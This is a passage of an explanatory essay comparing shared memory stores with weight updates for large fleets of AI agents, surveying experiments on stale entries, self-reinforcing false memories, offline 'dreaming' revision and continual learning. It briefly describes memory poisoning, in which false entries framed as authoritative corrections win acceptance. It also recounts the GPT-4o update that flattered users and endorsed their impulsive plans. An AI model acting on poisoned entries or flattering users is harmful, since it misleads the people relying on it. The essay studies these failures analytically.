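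In the runs with GPT-4o mini, the agent rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. An agent in the running example might similarly use another service's date format. Zhu and colleagues had asked for the value alone, which discourages an agent from admitting that it doesn't know. But when they asked agents to do a task that depended on the value, such as drafting an email, most of the failed replies still looked complete.

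### Entries that were once true

An outdated entry ranks high because it is about the right subject. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of keeping such entries. A simulated agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks. Partway through, the tool that had worked began to fail and another began to work, and the agent was not told. Over 50 runs, an agent that kept every entry succeeded in 21% of the tasks after the change, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory.

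A store that replaced each entry after a new success also scored 21%. The agent kept following the old entry, so it never had the success that would have replaced it. In such a case, the store has to count failures against the entry.

TEPA, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, counts them. Each entry has a key, such as "payment service, date format", and a value. The software counts the later observations that support the value (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

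q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It withdraws an entry when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or when the recent success rate falls below 34%. The second rule matters most for an entry with a good record. After eight successes, an entry would need 21 failures to bring q below 0.3, but only two to trigger the second rule if the recent rate covers the last three outcomes. Withdrawn entries go to an archive, where people can inspect them and the software can restore them. With this method, the agent succeeded in 95% of tasks after the change.

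A collective can use such a rule faster than a single agent. If 1,000 tasks a day need the date format, one arrives about every 86 seconds, so two failures accumulate in about three minutes. This works only if instances report what happened when they used each entry.

The agent in the tool test was a fixed program, so the figures show how different storage rules behave, without showing how often a language model would follow a stale entry. Zhou and colleagues also give a general condition for a store to be worse than none:

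ξη > b

Here ξ is the probability that the search returns a stale entry, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and b is the improvement in the success rate from entries that are still correct. If the search returns the old date format in 60% of payment tasks and instances follow it half the time, it causes 30% of payment tasks to fail. For the store to be worth reading, its other entries have to prevent at least that many failures.

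Simply overwriting the old value is enough when the new fact arrives directly. In a test with a real language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on questions about facts that had changed, TEPA and a store that overwrote old values both scored 89%, while a store that kept everything scored 58%. TEPA scored only 4% on questions that required several linked facts, where the main difficulty was finding the whole chain.

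Removing stale entries doesn't guarantee that a store is useful. In another simulation, users' preferences reversed partway through. After the reversal, the success rate was 14% with a store that kept everything and 84% with no memory. A version of TEPA that also tested new entries reached 87%, but over the whole run it was no better than having no memory.

TEPA also needs a key that identifies which entries are about the same thing. Such a key is easy to define for a date format. But two procedures for diagnosing flaky tests may contradict each other in one step and agree on the rest, and no obvious key captures that partial conflict.

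Overwriting memory to remove outdated facts can also delete facts that should be kept. With GPT-6 Luna, Zhu and colleagues found that the store of raw history gave an outdated value for 54% of the facts that had changed. A system that repeatedly rewrote its memory to fit a word limit did so for only 4%, but by the last session it had lost 97% of the facts tested for retention. When Claude Haiku 5.5 managed its own notes, it lost only 1% of facts and gave outdated values for 4%. However, all its notes fitted into its context, which the notes of ten thousand instances would not.

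### Mistakes that instances copy

A store can also fill with entries that were never true. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this process in isolation in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. Their agent read a random selection of entries, answered a question and added its answer as a new entry, never deleting anything. In the main test, the researchers made 90% of the starting entries false and then let the agent run without intervening.

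Of 220 runs, 173 ended with a store of mostly false entries, 39 with a store of mostly true ones, and 8 in between. In an early batch, seven stores ended mostly false, and four of those came within two entries of the maximum possible share of false entries, 99.4%. The share couldn't reach 100% because the true entry each store started with was still there.

The reason for the two extremes is that each new entry depends on the entries before it. Suppose a share f of n entries is false, and the agent writes a false entry with probability g(f). Adding one entry changes the false share by about

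(g(f) − f) / n

on average. If 60 of 100 entries are false and the agent then writes a false one 70% of the time, the false share rises by about a tenth of a percentage point per entry. If it writes a false one only 50% of the time, the share falls just as fast. In a store of 10,000 entries, the same gap would move the share a hundredth as far. Early entries therefore have the most influence, and Chen and colleagues found that the direction was usually set within the first few steps.

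More capable models had the same problem. In a test with leading models, 85% of stores ended up mostly false, including all 20 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. What the model already knew mattered more than how capable it was. When every entry it read was false, the model copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts it knew least well and 41% of the time for those it knew best. This matters because the lessons a collective most needs to share, such as a new date format, are ones the model doesn't already know.

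The test leaves out evidence from outside the store, which most working agents have. If an instance copies a wrong date format, the payment fails. A wrong theory about why a software test fails intermittently is more dangerous, because that test may pass on the next run whatever the instance did. The exact figures also don't carry over to ordinary stores, because they depend on the retrieval method. When Chen and colleagues replaced random selection with an embedding search, the share of stores that ended mostly false changed by 50 percentage points.

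Deliberate poisoning exploits the same trust. Ding and colleagues found that, with keyword search, wording a false entry as an authoritative correction raised its acceptance rate from 2% to 26%.

### Why some stores stay clean

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) looked for pollution in ordinary use and found none. GPT-5 mini worked through series of 100 and 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, storing a record of every attempt, successful or not. In the series of 100, it solved an average of 86 tasks without memory and 97.5 when it kept every record. In the series of 200, it solved 182 without memory and 192 with it.

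Reddy then added three records of failed attempts for every real one, making 75% of the store junk. The share of retrieved records that were both relevant and successful fell from 20% to 12%, but the agent solved 95 of 100 tasks with the full store, compared with 88 without memory.

These results are consistent with the others because the conditions were much easier. The store held just 200 entries, so with ε at 1 in 100,000, an average of 0.002 entries would outrank the right one. The household tasks followed the same rules throughout, so successful records didn't become outdated, and the simulator determined whether each attempt had succeeded. GPT-5 mini could also solve most tasks without help, so bad entries could do little harm. Zhou and colleagues tested a store without stable rules, Chen and colleagues tested one without an outside check, and both saw severe damage in stores of a similar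 size.

A coding collective has some of the same protection because tests and error messages check many of its lessons. But the software it uses keeps changing, and its store could be thousands of times larger than Reddy's.

### Deleting entries and testing new ones

*Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it. The simplest form of upkeep is eviction, or deleting entries to keep the store within a limit. In the example above, a limit of 50,000 entries would hold εS at 0.5.

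Reddy compared ways of choosing which records to delete from a store limited to 50. On ordinary tasks the choice hardly mattered, and a store of 50 records was about as useful as one of 200. With the planted failures, deleting the oldest records let the share of useful results fall from 16% to 4%, because a record's age is unrelated to whether the attempt worked. Deleting records by a score that also counted success, repetition and past usefulness kept the share at about 17%. The planted records were the kind that this score penalises, so other kinds of junk might be harder to remove.

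Eviction can also delete valuable lessons that are rarely needed. Under a rule like GitHub's, which removes entries after 28 days without use, a lesson about filing annual tax reports would disappear long before the next reports were due. When storage is tight, the system must constantly choose what to delete. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a memory store for its managed agents holds at most 2,000 memories. The collective in the running example would fill one in about three minutes if every task added an entry.

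A promotion gate keeps a new entry out of general use until it passes a test. The version of TEPA that tests new entries runs three trials by default. The first checks that the entry helps with a task it should help with, the second that it does no harm where it shouldn't apply, and the third that it doesn't affect an unrelated area. An entry must pass the first trial and at least one of the other two. Testing everything the collective writes would take three million trial tasks a day, three times its real workload, so this would be practical only for lessons that a company plans to share widely.

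A gate that takes less work is to compare each new entry with the store and reject it if they disagree. Chen and colleagues tried this on stores that began mostly false, and the share of false entries rose to 99.3% with every model, because the gate rejected true entries that disagreed with the false majority. Labelling entries by source changed the outcome only when the label was a good indicator of whether an entry was true.

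Adding verified facts worked better, but the timing mattered more than the amount. Without them, 47% of stores in that comparison ended up mostly false. The same number of verified facts reduced this to 20% on the best schedule but only to 40% on the worst. A company with a limited budget for checking should probably spend much of it soon after a store is created or a new topic is added to it.

Companies can also limit who can write to the shared memory. Anthropic lets developers give agents read-only access to a memory store, so a company could let all its instances read the main store but only a few reviewers change it.

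### Revising notes offline

Deleting or testing a partly wrong entry doesn't repair it. In November 2026, Anthropic published experiments on dreaming, its scheduled review of past sessions and notes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes them in detail.

Some tests looked at what different versions of Claude write down. In one, Claude played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for its notes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 had written 9 files in two folders, plus one summary file, and earned four badges.

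Sonnet 3.7 kept a file for each battle, item and character, and many of these soon became outdated. It spent more and more time managing its files. At one point it created six and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 mostly recorded plans, routes and rules that the game wouldn't show it again. Since Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, the extra badges can't all be due to better notes.

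Even a short set of notes can contain a doubtful lesson. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the rhythm after three failures. One success is weak evidence that the rhythm made the difference, but if ten thousand players shared this note, they would all follow the rule.

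In another experiment, Claude answered a series of questions about a database, learned the correct answer to each and could leave notes for later sessions. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 5 usually recorded a rule and how it knew the rule was right. When Anthropic told Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. But the weaker Sonnet 4.6 needed guidance, and its score nearly doubled when it was instructed to read its notes first and test its guesses.

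The clearest test of dreaming involved a wrong note about a map. In Pokémon Red, the player has to cross Mount Moon from west to east. Claude used a building near the mountain as a landmark but recorded that it was on the eastern side, when it was on the western side. When Claude left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already crossed the mountain. It walked off a one-way ledge and landed back on the earlier part of the route. This should have made Claude doubt the note, but it decided that it had merely walked too far west. It fell three times and never reached the next city.

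Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the same folder of notes. Claude compared the note with the session logs, found the mistake and corrected it. With the new note, it crossed the mountain and reached the city. This was a single case, but it shows why a store should keep raw logs as well as lessons, because without the logs Claude would have had only its own mistaken note to check.

Dreaming can also organise a store. Anthropic gave Opus 5 agents about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought, and had them build a wiki. Each session continued the work of the one before, adding pages, merging duplicates and checking claims against the files. Anthropic then scored answers to 25 questions about the files. When Claude could use only the wiki, its answers met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128.

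Searching the original files without the wiki scored 53%, slightly better than using the wiki alone, even after all that work on it. Using both scored highest, at 61%, and took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone. The wiki evidently worked better as a guide to the files than as a replacement for them.

In one legal task, Claude turned 10 documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes. In another task, where a search could find most answers in a single document, a wiki brought no clear gain.

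In another legal task, several agents filled in the same table of contract terms at once and overwrote one another's work, a problem that affects any store with many writers. A brief that Claude wrote from the resulting wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts (72%) that Anthropic was looking for.

This can happen when two agents open the same version of a page. The first saves its changes, and then the second saves a version without them. If instances edit a page 1,000 times a day and each edit takes 30 seconds from opening to saving, another instance will save a change during about 29% of edits. At ten edits a day, this falls to about 0.3%.

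Anthropic had Claude study the failures and rewrite its own instructions for building the wiki. In the new version, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent, that quoted the terms word for word. Coverage improved. Software can also prevent overwriting directly. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store that many agents can edit at the same time without losing one another's changes, though this doesn't make a crowded table a good summary.

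How well offline revision works also depends on which model does it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through a test of a memory that the model rewrites, the share of stored facts that survived to the end was 64 percentage points lower than without the change. Replacing the model hardly affected stores that kept the original text. A company that updates its model often should therefore keep the source material and test how well each new model maintains the memory before letting it revise the whole store.

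### A bad lesson in the weights

A model doesn't search for lessons stored in its weights at run time, so irrelevant lessons can't displace the right one in the same way. The closest equivalent is forgetting, in which new training damages an old ability. Outdated facts and mistakes can also enter the weights, and they reach every instance that receives the update.

OpenAI had such a failure on April 24 and 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

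The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Their approval couldn't reveal its sycophancy, because the model had learned to win approval. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had no single entry it could delete to remove the flattery, so the rollback also removed the update's other changes, including attempts to make better use of memory and newer data.

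The update reached so many people that OpenAI noticed the fault within days. A memory entry that only ten tasks a month retrieve could stay wrong for years.

| | Bad entry in a shared store | Bad lesson in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Instances that retrieve it, or every instance if it is in a playbook | Every instance that has the update |
| Provenance | A log can identify the agent and session that wrote it | Engineers can identify the update, but rarely the episode |
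| Deletion | Remove or correct the entry and anything based on it | Train again or edit the weights, at some risk to other abilities |
| Rollback | Restore one entry, one page or the whole store | Restore the earlier model and lose everything the update taught |

Anthropic's managed store tracks provenance by recording which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or remove content from the history. But undoing an old error can be almost as imprecise in a store as in the weights. If an instance writes a false lesson on Monday and the company finds it on Thursday, other instances may have built on it in any of the three million entries written since. Deleting the original leaves those entries in place, and restoring the store to its state before the error also discards three days of good lessons.

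Restoring an earlier model also leaves the store unchanged. If a flattering model had spent three days writing notes that praised users' bad plans, the restored model would still read those notes. With a log of sessions, the company could find everything the faulty version wrote, then either remove it or check it against the original conversations.

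## Experiments that put the same experience in weights and in memory

Errors build up in both shared weights and shared memory, so a company choosing between them also needs to know which one improves its instances' work more. Few experiments test this directly. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) point out in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* that most studies compare complete systems, which differ in the experience they use as well as in where they store it.

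### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a company has 500 logs and wants to know whether its coding agents would gain more from training on them or from reading notes about them. Both versions of the agents must start from the same model and learn from the same logs. If the trained version saw only successful attempts while the notes also covered failures, the version with notes might do better just because it had more information.

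The two versions also need similar budgets, which is harder to arrange because the cheaper option depends on how many tasks follow.

Any extra text or training can change a model's behavior, so researchers also need to test lessons with the useful content scrambled. Wu and colleagues did this with agents that operate phone apps. Random notes from other apps lowered the agents' success rate by 1.6 points, and shuffled notes or training examples changed it by at most 1.1 points. Genuine lessons raised it by up to 6.7 points, so most of that gain must have come from their content.

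Finally, the tests have to cover old abilities as well as new ones, so researchers test the model on every task after each stage of learning. Let R_{i,j} be the score on task j after stage i, with stage 0 meaning before any learning. For K tasks, two averages summarise how the stages affect one another:

Backward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k})

Forward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k=2}^{K} (R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k})

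A negative backward transfer means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helps with a task the model hasn't studied yet. Suppose a coding agent learns to handle payments and then learns to debug flaky tests:

| When tested | Payment tasks solved | Debugging tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 40% | 30% |
| After learning payments | 70% | 36% |
| After learning debugging | 62% | 65% |

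Backward transfer is 62 − 70 = −8 points, because learning to debug made the agent worse at payments. Forward transfer is 36 − 30 = 6 points, because learning about payments helped a little with debugging. Neither number includes the rise from 36% to 65% when the agent studied debugging itself. An agent that never learned anything would score zero on both measures and appear to forget less than this one, so the measures are useful only alongside the scores on the new tasks.

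### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* applies tests of this kind to eight methods, mostly on the same model, Qwen3-8B. GEPA and ACE change only text. GEPA carries one prompt from each stage to the next, and ACE carries one playbook. SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO change all the weights. SDPO trains a model to prefer its higher-scoring attempts to its lower-scoring ones. The other two are cartridges and In-place TTT, which adjusts some weights for each input and resets them before the next.

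The model first learned tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised the score on financial questions by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain was lost during the biology stage. ACE showed a similar pattern but was slightly more stable. SDFT and SDPO finished above their starting scores in finance and biology, and at about 55% to 60% in tool use. Cartridges and In-place TTT forgot less than the text methods but learned little.

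GEPA's loss may partly come from how answers were scored. Financial answers had to appear in a box and biology answers inside a tag, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt rewritten for biology could therefore lower the finance score just by changing how the model formats its answers.

More generally, the overwriting in this experiment doesn't show that a searchable shared store would fail. GEPA and ACE load the same prompt or playbook for every task, so an edit that helps with biology can remove or contradict advice on finance. A searchable store would put the biology lessons in separate entries and leave the finance entries unchanged, though a search for finance advice might still miss them.

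To find changed facts, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. In each of three stages, the model learned from 500 changed facts, such as São Paulo's twin cities. The researchers then tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged facts that never appeared in training.

GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 18% in the first stage and 24% in the third. Over the same period, its score on stable facts fell from 32% to 26%, a drop of only three questions out of 50. GEPA chose prompts solely by their results on changed facts, so prompts that did worse on stable facts were not penalised.

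SDFT had almost the opposite strengths. Its score on stable facts fell from about 30% to 15%, although it had learned most steadily across the three subjects. GRPO, the best weight-updating method, averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a best gain of 6.2 points, without sacrificing accuracy on stable ones.

A cleaner version of the test removes much of this contrast. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat a name or reorder a list, so the researchers kept the types of fact with a single clear answer and used a language model to filter out cosmetic changes. They also gave partial credit for partly correct answers. In this version, SDFT no longer damaged stable facts, but neither SDFT nor SFT learned the changed ones. SDPO and GRPO scored about 0.22 out of 1 on the last set, where SDPO had started at 0.17. Noisy questions therefore probably caused much of the apparent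 damage from SDFT, but changing a fact through training was still difficult.

In the third setting, the model had to learn a weak pattern. It read a company's annual report and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. Before training, it was right about half the time. It then trained on reports filed from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time.

SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while its accuracy on past years stayed near 50%. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting future years. GEPA had filled its prompt with generic advice on financial analysis. GRPO rewards any attempt that happens to be right, which can reinforce bad reasoning when share prices are this hard to predict.

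However, the evidence for SDFT is thin. The data stop at 2020, so its final score on future reports comes from a single year with about 50 test reports. Coin tosses would get at least 31 out of 50 right about 6% of the time.

In the last setting, agents worked through chains of tasks in web apps such as Gmail. An agent might have to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a particular email. Software checked the app after each step, and a chain counted as a success only if every step worked. These are the results for chains of three steps:

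| Model and method | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with an ACE playbook | 32.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with SFT | 0% | 40.0% |

Both methods clearly helped, but the table can't show which helps more, because one model is four times the size of the other and the methods used different experience. ACE built its playbook from about 25 to 30 chains, with no separate test set, so some of its gain may come from having seen the same tasks before. SFT used more than a thousand successful attempts by the larger model. The smaller model outperformed its untrained teacher, which is possible because the training data excluded the teacher's failures.

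Even among the methods tested on Qwen3-8B, conditions differed. On the three subjects, SFT used one-tenth of SDFT's learning rate because a higher rate made the model collapse. Cartridges and In-place TTT learned the Wikipedia material from whole articles, while SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO learned it from short questions and answers. So the study is better evidence about what goes wrong with each method than about how the methods rank exactly.

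### Keeping the whole history in context

In *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided overwriting by keeping all the earlier text. They divided *Hamlet* into episodes, changed the characters' names and questioned a model after each episode. With Llama 3.1 8B, they compared putting the earlier episodes or summaries of them into context with storing them in the weights through a LoRA adapter or knowledge editing.

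| Method | Character's own identity | Past events | Changing relationships | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing | 67.3 | 43.7 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| LoRA | 69.1 | 53.6 | 22.7 | 25.6 |
| Summaries in context | 73.5 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 47.0 |
| Full episodes in context | 74.2 | 58.8 | 43.7 | 58.0 |

The overall scores are hard to interpret because they can't be averages of the three category scores. No single weighting of the categories produces both 25.6 for LoRA and 58.0 for the full episodes. The category scores are more informative. LoRA did almost as well as the summaries on past events but only about half as well on relationships that changed during the story. To answer questions about those relationships, a model has to use their latest state rather than an earlier one.

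The model may also have recognised the play, since it sometimes predicted later events despite the new names. But summaries in context still beat both weight methods on newly written scripts, scoring 50.2, compared with 40.7 for LoRA and 34.0 for editing.

This result provides little evidence about retrieval, although it is often taken as a win for external memory. The model had the relevant history in its context for every question, so it didn't have to search for it. This was possible because a play fits in a context of 128,000 tokens, but a million logs a day would not. Even without having to search, the model generally scored lower as the story grew longer.

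### Adding a store to fixed weights

Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, tested memory that an agent has to retrieve. A simulated robot arm must come within 5 centimetres of a cube. A model uses the camera image to choose a target position, software moves the arm towards it, and the cycle repeats. Tu preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main tests in advance to prevent picking the most flattering comparison afterwards.

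The teacher was Gemma 4 31B with a store of notes on its past attempts. At the start of each attempt, it retrieved notes from similar situations, along with their camera images. It succeeded in 49% of attempts with this store and 22% without it.

Tu then trained four adapters for the same model on the teacher's attempts. All four learned from the same 992 useful steps, along with examples of bad ones, but their outputs differed. One wrote only actions, while the other three also wrote the teacher's reasoning, the gist of the notes the teacher had retrieved, or both. Each version made 100 attempts from the same set of starting positions, and later runs also gave them access to the teacher's store.

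| What the adapter learned to write | Successes without the store | Successes with the store |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | Not tested on these positions | 48 |
| Actions | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 |
| Gist of notes and actions | 19 | 55 |
| Gist, reasoning and actions | 26 | 53 |

The main test of memory in the weights compared the adapter trained on everything with the one trained only on actions. They scored 26 and 25, so adding the lessons to the training data made no detectable difference. But giving the store to the adapter trained on reasoning and actions raised its successes from 15 to 49 without changing its weights.

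That comparison wasn't preregistered. The preregistered one tested the same version, with its store, against the adapter that had learned to write the gist of the notes, and found a gap of 23 points. Tu later registered tests of the other three adapters with the store, and they gained between 27 and 36 points. The model did about as well with the store and no adapter.

The null result for training doesn't show that weights can't hold experience. With 100 attempts per version, the two scores had to differ by about 14 points to count as significant. If the lessons had added 10 points, the smallest benefit Tu set out to find, the test would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The experiment also covered only one training method, one reaching task, one amount of data and one adapter size.

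Moreover, all four adapters learned from movements that the teacher's memory had already improved, so the main test measured whether writing out the lessons as well would help, not whether training on the experience helps at all. The training data also presented the lessons only as text, while the store supplied images too, and Tu didn't test them separately.

The arm's first movements suggest why the store helped. With the store, every version tended to make a larger correction when the starting position needed one, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.49. Without it, none of the adapters did this. Tu concludes that training taught the model an average correction, while the retrieved notes helped it choose a correction for the situation. For example, if half the starting positions need a correction of 2 centimetres and the rest need 10, an arm that always corrects by the average of 6 centimetres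 is off by 4 centimetres every time.

Tu also argues that weights can only approximate a situation-specific correction with a constant. That isn't true in general, because a model's output depends on its input. With enough examples, the model could learn to move further when the cube is further away. Tu accepts that more data or a larger adapter might have changed the result.

The store also helped less on a harder task, where it raised successes from 14 to 20 out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. The store for this task had notes on 100 attempts instead of 547, and only about 28 of them included a success with the arm being tested. Most of the extra successes came when the arm started fairly close to its target. The notes seem to have helped the model move the arm in the right direction without giving the model the skill to complete a longer movement.

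### Training a model to use its store

Training can be combined with a memory store. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained models with retrieved experience in their context so that they could learn to use it. The tasks were household tasks in ALFWorld and simulated school science in ScienceWorld. The researchers trained the models on types of task they called easy, then tested them on other types they called hard. Before each attempt, the system retrieved two complete logs of earlier attempts by a scripted expert.

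On the hard household tasks, the success rates were:

| Model | Store only | Training only | Store added after training | Trained to use the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5% | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 54.1% | 23.0% | 68.9% | 91.8% |

Gemma's scores show that the benefit of stored logs depends heavily on how well the model can use them. Gemma already had useful logs in its context but could hardly use them until it practised doing so during training. On the hard science tasks, the same training raised Ministral's success rate to 42.2%, compared with 28.1% when the store was added after training. It also helped both versions of Qwen, but Gemma stayed at about 6%.

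The first two columns don't compare equal experience, because the store contained expert attempts at the hard types of task, which were absent from the models' training. When untrained Ministral could retrieve only logs of easy tasks, it solved 11% of the hard ones instead of 47%. The store led to better results largely because it gave the models new experience without retraining. That is a real advantage, but it is different from storing the same experience more effectively.

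The easy tasks are a fairer test, because the training data and the store both came from attempts at those types of task. On easy household tasks, training alone beat the store alone with all four models; Ministral scored 98.6% with training and 54.8% with the store. On easy science tasks, training did better with two models and the store did better with the other two.

A model trained to use logs could also learn from few or flawed ones. Ministral still did well with only five expert logs for each hard type of task, or with logs from a larger language model that made more mistakes. Reading its own first attempts, all of which had failed, improved its results on household tasks but worsened them on science tasks. All of these stores were fixed during the tests, so the experiments don't show whether the trained skill would still work despite the kinds of pollution that build up in a large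 shared store over months of use.

### How the answer depends on the lesson

A single log can contain lessons that suit different channels, so Wu and colleagues divided their agents' experience into four kinds of item and tested each separately. They either put the items into the agents' context as notes or trained an adapter on the same items. The tests used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on new tasks in a simulated phone.

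They also measured two properties of each kind of item before training. Recurrence, r, is how often the item comes up again in unrelated tasks in the same app. State-dependence, κ, is how much the item's usefulness depends on the app being in the same state as before. The last column gives the success rate with training minus the rate with notes.

| Kind of item | r | κ | Training minus notes |
|---|---|---|---|
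| Where a button is on the screen | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 points |
| An action that failed and the one that worked instead | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 points |
| What must be true before an action will work | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 points |
| A short sequence of steps | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 points |

Wu and colleagues fitted a simple rule to these results:

score = 11.29r − 5.73κ − 1.28

Items with a positive score go into the weights, and items with a negative score go into the notes. Button positions score 4.40 − 0.57 − 1.28, or about 2.5, while short sequences of steps score about −4.5. When the researchers fitted the rule without data from one of the three models, it predicted the better channel for that model every time, both on the simulated phone and on a second set of Android tasks.

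This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the items fall into only four clusters and a straight line can easily separate two of them from the other two. Splitting two of the clusters gave a better test. Among the preconditions in the third row, the half that recurred more often did 2.9 points better in the weights, while the other half did 2.1 points better as notes. The failed actions split the same way, as the rule had predicted.

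Following the rule also improved the agents' performance. Averaged over the three models, they solved 19% of the simulated phone tasks with no experience, about 28% with all experience in one channel, 33% with each kind of item assigned according to the rule, and 24% with those assignments reversed. These are small models doing one type of work, so the numbers in the formula won't carry over directly to coding agents, but the two properties help explain the other experiments.

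Facts that change belong in an external store where new values replace old ones. Wu and colleagues trained agents on one version of some apps and tested them on the next. The outdated training lowered success by 8.4 points, while notes on the new version raised it by 3.3 points in agents without that training. Agents that had both did between 2.7 and 12.7 points worse than agents with the notes alone. New notes don't fully undo outdated training, so if a company trains its agents on a payment service's date format, they may fail more often after the format changes, even if every instance receives the correction.

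**Stable facts** can belong in either weights or notes, depending on how often instances need them. Button positions did better in the weights because they came up repeatedly and meant the same thing each time. A lasting fact about one customer's project would come up too rarely to learn well and is better kept as a note. Repetition in training also matters. When Wu and colleagues copied every short sequence of steps eight times in the training data, the disadvantage of training relative to notes shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8.

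**Procedures** are the least settled case. The sequences for which notes worked better were only three steps long and rarely useful outside one kind of task. Tu's robot also needed advice that suited its starting position. But the models that Ferraz and colleagues trained learned whole household routines and beat retrieval on familiar types of task. The debugging procedure in the running example is useful in almost any project, which is a reason to train it, but many of its steps depend on the previous test's result. The best-supported approach is to train the general habit and retrieve worked examples for unfamiliar cases, ideally with a model that has practised using them.

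**Weak statistical patterns** probably belong in the weights, because no single episode contains a lesson that an instance could write down. The share-price experiment weakly supports this. Cursor's Tab model gives stronger evidence that training can pick up such a pattern, since it learned when to stay silent from millions of accepted and rejected suggestions. Cursor didn't test whether notes could do the same. An offline review of many logs might find a pattern and reduce it to a rule, such as a threshold for making a suggestion. That rule could go into a playbook as easily as into the weights.

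## Which channel scales better as instances multiply

Most of those experiments trained or equipped one agent at a time. Adding instances changes the comparison because it brings more experience to learn from, but also more writers, more readers and more duplicate lessons.

### Hinton's argument for exchanging weights

The best-known argument for sharing weight updates comes from Geoffrey Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). A digital model can run as many exact copies, so thousands of copies can each study different data and then average their changes to the weights. Every copy then gains from what all of them saw. Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

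Hinton also says, in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weights. A summary of another talk, on the site Stellar Moments, gives a lower figure of a billion bits for two digital agents, which is still ten million times the roughly 100 bits in a sentence that one person tells another.

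Applied to a collective of agents, the argument is that all the copies have the same weights, so a change that helps one will work in any other. Each copy can compute such a change from its own experience, and averaging the changes gives every copy some of what the others learned. Copies that share weights should therefore learn from one another much faster than copies that share text, because an exchange of weights carries many more bits than a sentence.

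Hinton's own conclusion is narrower because he is comparing computers with people. People exchange sentences slowly, but a store can send an instance a million sentences in about a second. Text is limited by how much the instance can read at once. Letta puts the context limits of leading models at 200,000 to 1 million tokens. A million tokens is roughly 50,000 sentences, or 5 million bits at Hinton's rate of 100 bits per sentence. That is far less than a trillion bits, so the argument depends on how many of the trillion are useful.

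### How many of the bits are useful

Suppose the coding agents in the running example use a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. A full set of weight changes takes 140 gigabytes. If each task produces 20,000 tokens of text, at about four bytes per token, the 100 tasks an instance does each day produce 8 megabytes.

Everything the instance learned that day came from those 8 megabytes of text. Anyone with the same starting weights and training program could, in principle, recompute the weight changes from the text, so sending the changes gives the other copies no extra information about the world, even though it takes 17,500 times as much data as sending the logs.

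Averaging limits the exchange further. Ten thousand copies would send 1.4 million gigabytes in total, but each would get back a single average of 140 gigabytes. The average is the same size for ten copies as for ten million, so more copies' lessons have to fit into the same number of weights. If only one copy learned a lesson, averaging also divides the resulting weight change by the number of copies.

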